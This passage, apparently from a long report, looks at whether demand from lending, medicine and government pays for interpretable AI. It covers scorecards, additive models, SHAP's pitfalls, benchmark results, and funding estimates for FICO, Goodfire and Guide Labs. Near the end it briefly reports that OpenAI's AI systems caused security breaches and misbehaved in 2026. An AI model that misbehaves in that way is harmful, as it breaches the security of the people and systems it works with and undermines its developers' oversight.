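| Who checks, and when | The FDA, before sale, unless the product is exempt | Judges, auditors and journalists, usually after complaints |

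A medical supplier can sell one risk score to hundreds of hospitals and learn from each of them, although it may have to adjust the score to local patients. This kind of repetition moved solar panels down their learning curve. A city's fraud model depends on that city's records and laws, so the supplier has to start almost from the beginning in the next city. The Houston school district's arrangement with SAS was closer to the medical pattern, since many districts used EVAAS. But a supplier that depends on public bodies can lose a customer to a tied vote, as SAS did in 2016 when the district's board deadlocked over renewing a contract worth about $680,000.

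Hospitals and clinics that use exempt decision support are the most promising of these buyers, because a firm selling to them benefits from making its advice checkable and can sell the same product many times. The products are mostly scores and lists based on patient records. They are technically close to credit scoring and have little in common with the image models that dominate the FDA's list.

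## The models these sectors use, and what interpretability costs in accuracy

Lenders, hospitals and agencies mostly want models that calculate a score for each person from a few dozen facts in a table. The interpretable products on sale today descend from scoring methods of the 1950s. If they predict as well as opaque models, they don't need a protected market, but if they predict much worse, they will lose customers as soon as protection weakens.

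### The points-based scorecard

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, whose company is now called FICO, sold their first credit scorecard in 1958. Modern scorecards are usually built with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The modeller divides each input into bands. Length of credit history, for example, might be split into less than two years, two to five years, and more than five years. Fitting the regression to records of past loans then gives each band a weight.

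These weights are in log-odds. If one borrower in eleven defaults, the odds of default are 1 to 10, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. Log-odds suit a scorecard because a lender can add the contributions of separate factors and always convert the total to a probability between 0 and 1.

The modeller rescales the log-odds into points so that a clerk can add up whole numbers. She might have every 20 points double the odds of repayment, which makes one unit of log-odds equal to 20 / ln 2, or about 29 points.

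Scorecards are robust and easy to check, but they are crude. An applicant with 23 months of credit history may score far lower than one with 25 months. A given value of a factor also earns the same points whatever the rest of the application shows.

### Curves instead of bands

A GAM replaces these bands with curves. With terms for pairs of inputs included, its general formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

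For a loan, y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if she repays, so E[y] is the probability of default. The function g converts that probability, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is the starting value, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs, which the modeller can draw as a heat map.

Microsoft researchers released the explainable boosting machine, the kind of GAM that Amsterdam used in Smart Check, as free software in 2019. It fits its curves in turn:

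1. The program starts from β₀, which gives everyone the same forecast.
2. It takes one input, say income, and builds a very small decision tree that uses income alone to predict the errors in the current forecast. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the forecast.
3. It does the same for the next input, using the errors that remain. After the last input it returns to the first, and it repeats the cycle thousands of times.
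4. It adds up all the income trees. Each of them depends only on income, so their sum is a single curve. The program stores this curve as a table and discards the trees.
5. It searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that matter in combination, and fits surfaces for the strongest pairs.

The small steps keep the order of the inputs from mattering much. If income and savings carry similar information, a program that fitted income completely before savings would attribute nearly all of their shared effect to income.

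Thirty inputs make 435 possible pairs, so choosing which pairs to include in a model takes some skill. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large pre-trained models to help choose. Interpretable models would then learn from opaque ones, which is the reverse of what the hopeful claim needs.

### Constraints on direction

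A curve that follows the data closely might show risk falling between the third missed payment and the fourth, only because the few borrowers who missed four happened to repay. A monotonic constraint prevents this by requiring that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise.

Credit bureaus have applied the same idea to neural networks. Equifax has marketed a constrained network called NeuroDecision since 2018. The simplest way to build a monotone network is to code every input so that a higher value means a better applicant, and forbid negative weights. Increasing an input then raises every value that depends on it or leaves it unchanged, so an improvement in an applicant's record cannot lower her score.

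The lender can also use such a network to rank its reasons. It sets one input at a time to its best value, leaves the others unchanged, and notes how many points the applicant would gain. The input with the largest gain becomes the main reason. But the gain from one input still depends on the values of the others, so a set of charts can't show the whole model as it can for a GAM.

Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, recommends a further restriction in an article for the trade journal *Retail Banker International*. Developers limit the network's connections so that each internal unit combines only a few inputs, and experts then inspect the combinations and ban any they object to. For example, the age and limit of someone's oldest credit line might together reveal the person's age. Zoldi says lenders already use such networks where explanations are compulsory. He is describing his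 own company's approach, and he gives no accuracy figures.

### One loan decision in log-odds

In another invented example, a man asks a bank for $8,000 to repair his roof. The bank uses an additive model with five inputs and one interaction between two of them, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20 per cent.

| Input | His value | Contribution to log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|
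| Starting value, β₀ | | −2.20 |
| Debt payments relative to income | 48% | +0.85 |
| Length of credit history | 14 months | +0.60 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 4 | +0.35 |
| Late payments | None | −0.45 |
| Income | $52,000 | −0.20 |
| Debt and credit history together | | +0.25 |
| Total | | −0.80 |

The starting value alone gives a risk of 10 per cent. The total gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.80), or 31 per cent, so the bank refuses him.

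The bank ranks its reasons in log-odds because each reason's effect in percentage points depends on the order in which the bank adds them up. The 0.85 for debt always multiplies the odds of default by 2.3, but it raises the probability of default by 11 percentage points if counted first, straight after the starting value, and by 15 if counted last.

The bank must decide how to allocate the pair term between debt and credit history, because the notice to the applicant has no natural line for the two together. If the bank splits the 0.25 equally, debt contributes about 0.98, credit history 0.73 and recent applications 0.35, and the notice lists them in that order. If it assigns the whole 0.25 to credit history, debt and credit history tie at 0.85.

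The model also shows that a different level of debt would have changed the outcome. At a level where the debt curve and the pair term were both zero, his total would have been −1.90 and his risk 13 per cent, well within the bank's limit.

### SHAP, the cheaper substitute

A bank that already has an accurate opaque model can avoid this rebuilding by running SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the method in 2017. It adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

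SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, then fills in the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how far each moves the expected prediction. Because these amounts depend on the order, SHAP averages them over every possible order. Thirty inputs have more orders than any computer could try, so the software uses shortcuts.

SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between a model's prediction and the average. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 15 per cent risk when the average is 10. SHAP might attribute 2 percentage points to age, 4 to blood pressure and minus 1 to current medication. These numbers summarise the opaque model's behaviour. They look like the output of an additive model, but the opaque model did not add them up to reach its prediction.

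Correlated inputs can make the summary misleading. Suppose an opaque model predicts a 30 per cent risk of default for anyone with high debt and 10 per cent for everyone else. The model is also told whether the applicant has a store card, but ignores it. In the lender's records, half the applicants have high debt, and they are also the only ones with store cards. A woman with high debt and a store card applies.

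| Facts filled in | Average prediction for people who match them |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| High debt | 30% |
| Store card | 30% |
| Both | 30% |

Whichever of debt and the store card is added first raises the prediction from 20 to 30, and the other adds nothing. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each input 5 points. The letter would therefore list the card as a reason equal to debt, although the model never used it. If she cancelled the card and applied again, her score would be the same.

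A different version of SHAP breaks the correlation by filling in the missing inputs from other random applicants. Here it correctly gives debt all 10 points, but it has to run the model on people with high debt and no card, and the lender has never had such a customer.

Suppose a second model agrees with the first on every real applicant, but predicts 50 per cent for high debt without a card and 10 per cent for low debt with a card. This version of SHAP would give debt plus 15 points and the card minus 5. According to the explanation, the card counted in her favour, but that result comes entirely from predictions about people who do not exist.

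Correlations in real data are weaker than this, and so are the distortions, but the same problem can produce more serious errors. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the first version of her 2019 paper, discusses models that predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the American data she has studied. A separate explanatory model could match their predictions well while attributing them to race, even though race is not an input to the original models.

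Padmanabhan and colleagues add that SHAP values can be unstable for patients close to a decision boundary. The equivalent group in lending includes applicants who narrowly miss approval, and they have the most use for an accurate reason for the decision.

Correlation affects additive models too. An explainable boosting machine given both debt and the store card would probably divide the effect between them. But the model would then actually use the card, so cancelling it would change the score. The stated reason would be true of the model, even if store cards do not cause anyone to default.

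### The asthma patients

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a 1990s project. American researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

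Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma in the records had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The link between asthma and better outcomes was real, but a hospital that relied on it might have sent patients with asthma home. The researchers could not tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they recommended the less accurate logistic regression.

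In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues fitted an additive model with pair terms to the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. The model contained the same false lesson about asthma, and similar ones about chest pain and heart disease. This time the researchers could see these errors in the graphs, and an expert could correct a term by redrawing its graph or setting the term to zero.

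The readable model also predicted slightly better than the alternatives. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an opaque combination of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Readable and opaque models both learned the false lesson about asthma because it was in the data, although Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the case as a black-box model's error. Ordinary testing would not have caught it either. Tests at other hospitals exposed the X-ray network that relied on hospital-specific features, but a model with the false lesson about asthma would have passed such tests, because other hospitals would also have given asthma patients intensive care. This case is the strongest evidence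 that inspecting a model can reveal dangers that performance tests miss.

Even here, the method depended on someone knowing that asthma is dangerous and on the column being named "asthma". Deleting the asthma term may also leave part of the problem in place, because another input, such as wheezing, can carry the same pattern.

### The FICO challenge and Rudin's argument

In 2018 FICO held a competition in explainable machine learning with Google and several universities. Contestants received 23 facts about each of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. They were asked to build an opaque model to predict who would repay, and then explain it.

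Rudin's team at Duke chose to build an interpretable model rather than an opaque one. The model grouped the inputs into themes such as missed payments, computed a small, readable score for each, and combined the scores into a final risk estimate. It was correct a little over 70 per cent of the time, about as accurate as the best opaque models the team could train. FICO gave the team a special award. The main prize went to IBM researchers who used short logical rules, which are also interpretable by design.

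Rudin concludes from such cases that models can be accurate without being opaque when they use structured data with meaningful features, though many people assume otherwise. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

She also thinks that tests on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of interpretability, which is that people who can read a model find and fix mistakes in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Understanding the results and then cleaning the data improved the predictions much more.

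The competition supports her claim for data of that kind. But FICO had spent decades refining inputs such as "months since most recent delinquency", and much of the winning models' accuracy came from that earlier work. Defaults also depend on later events such as illness and redundancy, which no application form records. When chance determines so much of the outcome, good models of any type are about equally accurate. Images and ordinary text have neither such refined inputs nor outcomes that depend so much on chance.

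A model of three short rules, using only age and past offences, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors. But Rudin sees no obvious way for a company to profit from selling three rules.

### What recent benchmarks found

Broad reviews mostly agree with her about ordinary tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) covers 143 papers that compared the two types of model on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a test by Kruschel and colleagues in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five opaque ones on 20 datasets.

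A model described as "competitive" can still be slightly but consistently less accurate. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, compared several methods on six standard datasets, each split at random 1,000 times. They used the most readable version of the explainable boosting machine, which has no pair terms. It had a lower AUC than XGBoost, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, on all six datasets. The gap ranged from 0.001 in diagnosing breast cancer to 0.023 on a German credit dataset, where the scores were 0.792 and 0.815. Logistic regression, the simplest model, scored 0.758 on the German data. The explainable boosting machine therefore achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement a lender would get by switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, and at least that share on the other five datasets.

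Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a more demanding test, *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only the 51 that met their standards, such as representing a real prediction task. They worked with the developers of many of the models to run them properly, and they update the rankings as new models appear.

TabArena rates models by Elo, a system that originated in chess. A gap of d points means that the stronger model should win on a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of datasets, so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of the time. The ranking also includes a measure of how much a model loses by. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this measure, called improvability, as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's own, averaged over datasets. These are figures from October 2026, as *TabAbax* (2026) reports them, with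 all but the first model tuned and combined into ensembles:

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1410 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 71 per cent of datasets, but usually not by much. The improvability figures suggest that the explainable boosting machine's error is about 4 per cent higher. It does worst at predicting quantities, such as prices. On the 13 datasets of that kind, its average rank was 65th of 99 entries and LightGBM's was 36th, compared with 55th and 39th over all 51 datasets. Most decisions in lending and medicine depend on a yes-or-no outcome, where the accuracy gap is smaller.

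The explainable boosting machine is well behind the top-ranked model, which is a tabular foundation model. This is a neural network that its developers have trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, it predicts new cases without further training. Based on the Elo figures, the top-ranked model should beat the explainable boosting machine on 98 per cent of datasets. Based on the improvability figures, the explainable boosting machine's error is roughly 20 per cent higher.

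This gap has opened quickly. TabPFN version 2, a foundation model from January 2025, has an Elo of 1246 with its default settings, almost level with the additive model. This score somewhat understates its performance, because version 2 could not handle the larger datasets and the ranking substitutes a weaker model's results for the missing ones. Version 3.5 scores 1859. By November 2026, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the ranking had 109 entries and its leader had reached about 1998. Even on tabular data, which it is designed for, the additive model is not meeting Hoogma and colleagues' condition that a niche technology must improve faster than its rival.

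The gap is smaller in lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC at 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost and 0.715 for logistic regression. They estimated a 43 per cent probability that the difference between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost is too small to matter in practice. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was larger when data were scarce. With 750 loans, it scored 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression.

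Baesens and colleagues did not test a boosted additive model, so its rank is a guess. If it closed 60 per cent of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost, as it did on the German data, it would score about 0.736 and correctly order about 3 fewer pairs of borrowers in every 100 than TabPFN-3. Their logistic regression also lacked the carefully chosen bands of a real scorecard, so the comparison probably makes lenders' existing models look worse than they are.

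Despite its higher AUC, TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Lenders can correct this with a separate adjustment, but a lender that relied on the raw predictions would set aside too little money for losses.

These tests also leave out some conditions that lenders face. TabArena excludes data in which the passage of time matters, but lenders always apply a model in a later economy than the one that produced its training data. Zhao and Welsch found that their own additive model, built from simple thresholds, lost less accuracy than the alternatives on three datasets when they deleted or distorted some of the inputs. A lender with incomplete or inaccurate records might reasonably prefer it to a model that is more accurate on clean data.

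Additive models will probably fall further behind on data where many inputs interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy on such data because they have no terms for complex interactions. To avoid this loss, *XNNTab* (2025) uses a neural network for tables and makes it interpretable with sparse autoencoders, the tool whose reliability Adebayo doubts. The network beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and scored slightly below XGBoost on several. Here too, a technique developed mainly for language models is improving models for tables.

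Researchers have also begun to look inside the foundation models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers can detect the intermediate steps of simple arithmetic inside one such model. This work is still far from explaining why a loan was refused.

Rudin's claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy was well founded in 2018. It still roughly holds for credit data and in comparisons with boosted trees, but it no longer holds for tabular data in general when the comparison is with the newest opaque models.

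### Readable in principle

In the accuracy tests, an additive model counts as interpretable because of its form. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, object that a transparent structure is necessary for understanding but does not guarantee it. Whether people understand a model depends on who they are, what they already know and how large the model is.

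In research where people were shown a drawing of a decision tree and asked to name its most important input, they tended to choose the one at the top, which is not necessarily right. A short linear formula can also be hard to interpret if its inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word or an image. Readers can follow the formula and check the sum, but they can't tell what the inputs mean.

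Koike (2026) makes a similar complaint in *BAM* about additive models with pair terms. Their surfaces are often too jagged for a specialist to compare with what she knows about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a smooth hill or hollow of a standard shape. On six datasets, it matched the accuracy of ordinary additive models and came close to that of models with unrestricted pair terms. Some of the accuracy that interpretable models achieve on benchmarks may therefore come from parts that nobody can interpret.

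Sokol and Vogt also defend some explanations that a separate program produces after a decision, such as a statement that a smaller debt would have reversed a refusal. Their argument weakens the case for buying a GAM only to write letters to applicants. It has less force against giving one to a trained validator, who can learn to read the curves and has time to do so.

### What gets better with use

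If protected sales do produce learning, it should appear in the software, the constraints, the validation routines and the skills of the staff.

Software for fitting additive models improves as users report faults and ask for features, such as better treatment of missing values or tools for editing a curve. The fitting procedure does not require meaningful inputs and would work equally well on columns labelled x₁ to x₃₀, although the graphs would then be useless. But it needs a table with a manageable number of columns, and the text people give a language model does not come in that form.

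A lender adds constraints to its models as it discovers what goes wrong. After some years it has a list of inputs that may only raise the estimated risk, combinations of inputs that it forbids, and the correct wording for each reason. Every item depends on what an input means. Because everyone knows what a missed payment is, a modeller can require that more missed payments never improve a score.

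Staff can do some validation without understanding a model's inputs. They can compare forecasts with outcomes, test the model on later years, or check whether an update has changed its behaviour. Such a check is enough to show that TabPFN-3 underestimates defaults. Baesens and colleagues suggest that lenders with pre-trained models will need separate evidence about the general system, its use on their own loans, and each new version. These routines work as well for opaque models as for interpretable ones, so they give no reason to prefer the latter. Reviewing the curves does give a reason, but it requires inputs that the reviewer understands.

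Staff skills divide in the same way. An experienced validator is suspicious of results that look too good, and can apply that habit to any model. But she can see that a curve for asthma slopes the wrong way because she knows about asthma. That knowledge would not help her interpret one of a language model's millions of internal features until somebody had established what the feature represents, or had built the model around named concepts from the start, as Adebayo's company does.

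## How much money the demand for interpretability brings

Software, constraints and staff skills improve only while someone pays for the work. People tend to mix up three sums when they discuss how much regulated customers pay. The largest is everything that lenders, hospitals and agencies spend on AI and scoring. A smaller one is the extra they pay because a product is interpretable. The third is the part of that extra that suppliers spend on methods people outside the company can use, and only this part could help frontier developers.

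The three sums are related by a simple formula:

F = S × p × r

The funding that demand for interpretability brings is F = S × p × r, where S is a year's sales of AI and scoring products in the regulated sectors, p is the share of the price that customers pay for interpretability, and r is the share of that money that suppliers reinvest in methods others can use. Suppose a supplier sells $100 million of scoring systems a year, and its customers would have paid 10 per cent less for equally accurate opaque ones. If it spends 5 per cent of that difference on published research, F is $500,000, enough for one or two researchers. Suppliers don't publish p or r, so any estimate relies on indirect evidence.

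### What FICO earns and what it does with the money

FICO is the best-documented supplier because it sells little besides scores and decision software, mostly to lenders. Sanders (2026) reports revenue of $2.535 billion for the year to September 2026, up 27 per cent, in *Fair Isaac (NYSE:FICO) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.41 EPS*. FICO's accounts for the first nine months of that year show $1.24 billion from scores and $640 million from software and related services (FICO, 2026).

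The growth came largely from higher prices. FICO's revenue from selling scores to businesses rose 49 per cent in the June quarter, which the company attributes mainly to a higher price for each mortgage score. In the following quarter, according to Sanders, revenue from scores rose by a third while the number of new mortgages fell. FICO's scores, which are sold in a protected market, are getting more expensive, unlike solar panels, which got cheaper as sales grew.

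Lenders get an explanation with each FICO score, namely the key factors that lowered it. But they are also paying for a common standard, which 90 per cent of the top US lenders use. In October 2025 one of FICO's pricing plans charged $10 for a mortgage score, while the credit bureau Equifax offered the competing VantageScore for $4.50. Both scores come with key factors, so the explanation cannot account for the $5.50 difference. It accounts for only part of the other $4.50, which also pays for a prediction.

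FICO spent $157.5 million on research and development in those nine months, or 8.4 per cent of revenue. At that rate it would spend about $213 million over the full year on all its products, including fraud detection as well as credit scores. In the same nine months it spent $3.05 billion buying back its own shares, 19 times its research spending, and its long-term debt roughly doubled. It holds more than 200 patents, which limit what other firms can do with its discoveries. A protected market can evidently be very profitable and still pay for little research that anyone else can use.

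### What other buyers pay for

A lender's alternatives limit how high p can be. Suppose a supplier offers a bank an interpretable scoring system for $500,000. The bank could instead buy an equally accurate opaque system, run SHAP on it for free, and pay analysts $40,000 to check the explanations. It would have no reason to pay more than $40,000 extra for the interpretable system, so p is at most 8 per cent. If nobody checks the explanations, the bank can skip the analysts, and p falls towards zero.

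Some firms profit by selling lenders software that explains complex models after training. One of them, Zest AI, raised $200 million from a single investor in 2024. Its sales depend on lenders' need to explain their decisions, but the revenue does not fund the development of models that are interpretable by design.

Banks also pay their own staff to understand models. They don't report what validation costs, but we can estimate it roughly. If 60 American banks are large enough for the 2026 guidance on model risk to matter to them, and each employs 50 validators who cost $250,000 a year each, the total is $750 million a year. Very little of that reaches a supplier who could reinvest it, and much of it pays for checking opaque models.

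In medicine, p may be higher for software that qualifies for the FDA's exemption, but the market for such software is small. Menlo Ventures, an investor in both Anthropic and Goodfire, estimated that American health care spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025. About $600 million went to software that writes up doctors' notes and $450 million to medical coding and billing. That leaves roughly $350 million for everything else, including advice about patients.

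Public procurement adds less. Amsterdam's Smart Check project and Houston's proposed renewal of EVAAS were each worth well under $1 million. The Brookings Institution counted US federal AI contracts with a maximum value of $4.56 billion in the year to August 2023, but all except about $240 million of that was for defence. The government may have spent much less than these maximums.

### A low case and a high case

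| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| S, yearly sales | $2 billion | $25 billion |
| p, share paid for interpretability | 1% | 10% |
| r, share reinvested in methods others can use | 1% | 10% |
| F, yearly funding | $200,000 | $250 million |

The low case counts only FICO's scores, at about $1.65 billion a year, and the remaining $350 million of American health care's AI spending. It assumes nearly all customers would buy the same product without its explanations. To estimate r, it assumes that suppliers reinvest interpretability money at the same rate as FICO invests the rest of its revenue, and that outsiders can use about an eighth of the resulting research.

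The high case includes all sales by FICO and the three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. These total about $20 billion in their recent annual reports, although most of that is for data, and the bureaus' sales include FICO scores that they resell. Another $5 billion covers medicine and government, with room for growth. In this case, p is slightly above the ceiling in the bank example, and r corresponds to a supplier that spends a fifth of its revenue on research and shares half the results.

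The high estimate is 1,250 times the low one because small differences in three uncertain numbers multiply. The geometric mean, a natural midpoint for so wide a range, is about $7 million a year. The true figure is probably closer to that than to the high estimate, which would mean that lenders, hospitals and agencies pay more for shared interpretability research than FICO spends on all its research.

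### Why market forecasts are poor evidence

Published forecasts are far higher. A profile of Goodfire by Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, puts the "explainable AI market" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion in 2030, which implies growth of about 20 per cent a year.

Such forecasts may count spending that the demand for interpretability did not bring. Grand View Research, which sells one of them, divides its market into uses such as fraud detection, predictive maintenance and supply chain management. A factory that buys software to predict pump failures may want an explanation, but it would buy the software mainly for the prediction. If a forecaster counts the software's full price because it includes explanations, the result is a version of S that readers mistake for S × p.

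It is also hard to find companies earning this money. A $10 billion market would be about four times FICO's entire revenue. Yet Contrary Research's list of Goodfire's competitors includes Tilde, which had raised $8 million, and Wisent AI, which had raised at most £500,000. Large technology companies may earn more from explanation features, but they usually sell these as part of a bigger product, so forecasters have to guess how much of the price to assign to the features.

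The people who sell and use these forecasts have little reason to correct one that is too high. Research firms sell them to suppliers, suppliers put them in presentations to investors, and investors use them to justify investments they have already made. A forecast that split revenue by named supplier would be more useful, because readers could check it against company accounts.

### Goodfire and Guide Labs

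Two young companies sell interpretability as their main product. Goodfire makes tools for examining and changing the inside of neural networks, and Guide Labs, Adebayo's company, builds language models around named concepts.

| Company | Round | Announced or reported | Sum | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Goodfire | Series A | 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
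| Goodfire | Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital |
| Guide Labs | Seed | December 2025 | $9.3 million | Initialized Capital |

Goodfire's last funding round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That is investors' estimate of the company's worth, and most of it is not money the company can spend. The Guide Labs sum comes from Guide Labs itself. Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs*, gives a rounded figure of $9 million, apparently for the same funding round.

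All of this money comes from investors. It pays for research now, but investors supply it because they expect customers later, and it is not evidence that those customers exist. Some of it comes from Anthropic, a frontier AI company, which took part in the $50 million round. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei calls mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable. The hopeful claim is that protected sectors fund learning that reaches frontier companies, but in this case a frontier company is funding the specialist.

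Revenue from regulated customers is much harder to find. Goodfire's funding announcements list partners but no revenue. One partner is the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, but Goodfire describes that work mainly as scientific discovery and model improvement, and doesn't mention explaining decisions to patients. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names the health start-up Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire found that Prima Mente's model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA relied mainly on the fragments' length. Prima Mente learned something about biology from this, which is a good reason to pay for interpretability but is unrelated to any legal duty to give reasons.

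The best hint that Goodfire has a customer in finance comes from DFJ Growth, one of its investors. In *Goodfire*, Glein, Tu and Sirenko say that the company has done "highly targeted and efficient model tuning in financial services". They don't name a client or give a sum, and tuning a model is a different service from explaining a loan refusal. Venture Capital Access Online's press release *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) describes plans to expand partnerships in AI agents and life sciences but doesn't mention banks.

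Goodfire would have found it hard to earn much from its first product at its early prices. Contrary Research reports that the company charged $1.90 per million tokens (pieces of text) for work on a large model, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran at the limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed 200 such customers to bring in $10 million. Large customers may have negotiated higher limits, and Goodfire has since moved towards closer work with a few partners, which could pay far better.

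Guide Labs set out to serve regulated sectors. Y Combinator's *Guide Labs* (2024), the company's launch pitch, lists medicine, lending and drug discovery as fields where an answer without a reason is not enough. When it announced its funding, Guide Labs was still looking for organisations to test its model. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, the company introduced a product called Clarity in June 2026, so it has had little time to show whether those sectors will pay.

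OpenAI has considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which is far more than investors have put into the company and at least four times its value in February. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times after OpenAI's AI caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that they discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of one researcher, Nick Cammarata. OpenAI wanted to know why its own systems had misbehaved, a problem it would have had even without laws requiring explanations of credit scores.

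### Three yardsticks

Whether F is large depends on what it is supposed to fund. For a new method, the most natural comparison is interpretability research inside the frontier laboratories, but the laboratories don't publish what it costs. If 150 people do this work across the leading companies and each costs $2 million a year in pay, shares and computing power, the total would be $300 million a year. Half as many people would cost $150 million and twice as many would cost $600 million, and the real total could lie outside even that range.

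The cost of training a competitive model is better documented. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Companies also pay for experiments before the final run. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on work other than the final training of models it released.

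Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, though some of it has little to do with AI.

| Yardstick | Yearly or one-off cost | F = $200,000 | F = $7 million | F = $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research in frontier laboratories | $300 million (a guess) | 0.07% | 2% | 83% |
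| Final training of one competitive model | $1 billion | 0.02% | 0.7% | 25% |
| Capital spending of four companies | $740 billion | 0.00003% | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Hardly anyone expects the protected sectors to redirect the whole industry's investment, for instance by paying for a separate set of data centres devoted to interpretable AI. The comparison in the last row, where the four companies spend $7 million about every five minutes, is therefore not a fair reason to dismiss the hopeful claim.

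The cost of a training run is the relevant comparison for the version of the claim in which a specialist builds an interpretable model to compete with the best opaque ones. Even in the high case, paying for one final run would take four years, and by then the best models would have improved. A company that follows the leaders can train a model for less. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, which is within reach in the middle case. But that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek already had the chips and an experienced team.

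A method costs far less than a model, because its inventors don't have to pay for everyone else to use it. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had eight authors, and their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Guide Labs built a language model with eight billion parameters after raising less than $10 million. With $7 million a year, the protected sectors could pay for a demonstration of that size every year or two. A frontier company could then decide whether to try the method on a larger model.

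Testing a method on the largest models is more expensive, but the frontier companies have the computers and the models, and they might run those tests themselves if a small demonstration looked good enough. So the low case provides too little money to develop a method that frontier companies would adopt, the middle case might provide enough, and the high case would provide plenty. None of the three is enough to fund a competing model without other investors.

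### If a frontier laboratory makes the sale

The amount could be larger if a frontier laboratory sells to the protected sectors itself, as Amodei hopes Anthropic will. If such a company sells $10 billion of AI a year to banks, insurers and hospitals, 2 per cent of those sales depend on interpretability, and the company reinvests a quarter of that 2 per cent, F is $50 million. This is seven times the middle case, and the money would go directly to people who work on frontier models.

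The 2 per cent is the weakest figure. Banks and hospitals already buy general-purpose models whose makers can't explain most of what happens inside them, so for many uses p must be close to zero. It would rise if the makers developed explanations good enough for uses that the law now makes difficult, such as deciding on a mortgage. A company would then have to do the interpretability research before earning the revenue, and pay for it from other funds, as Anthropic has done.

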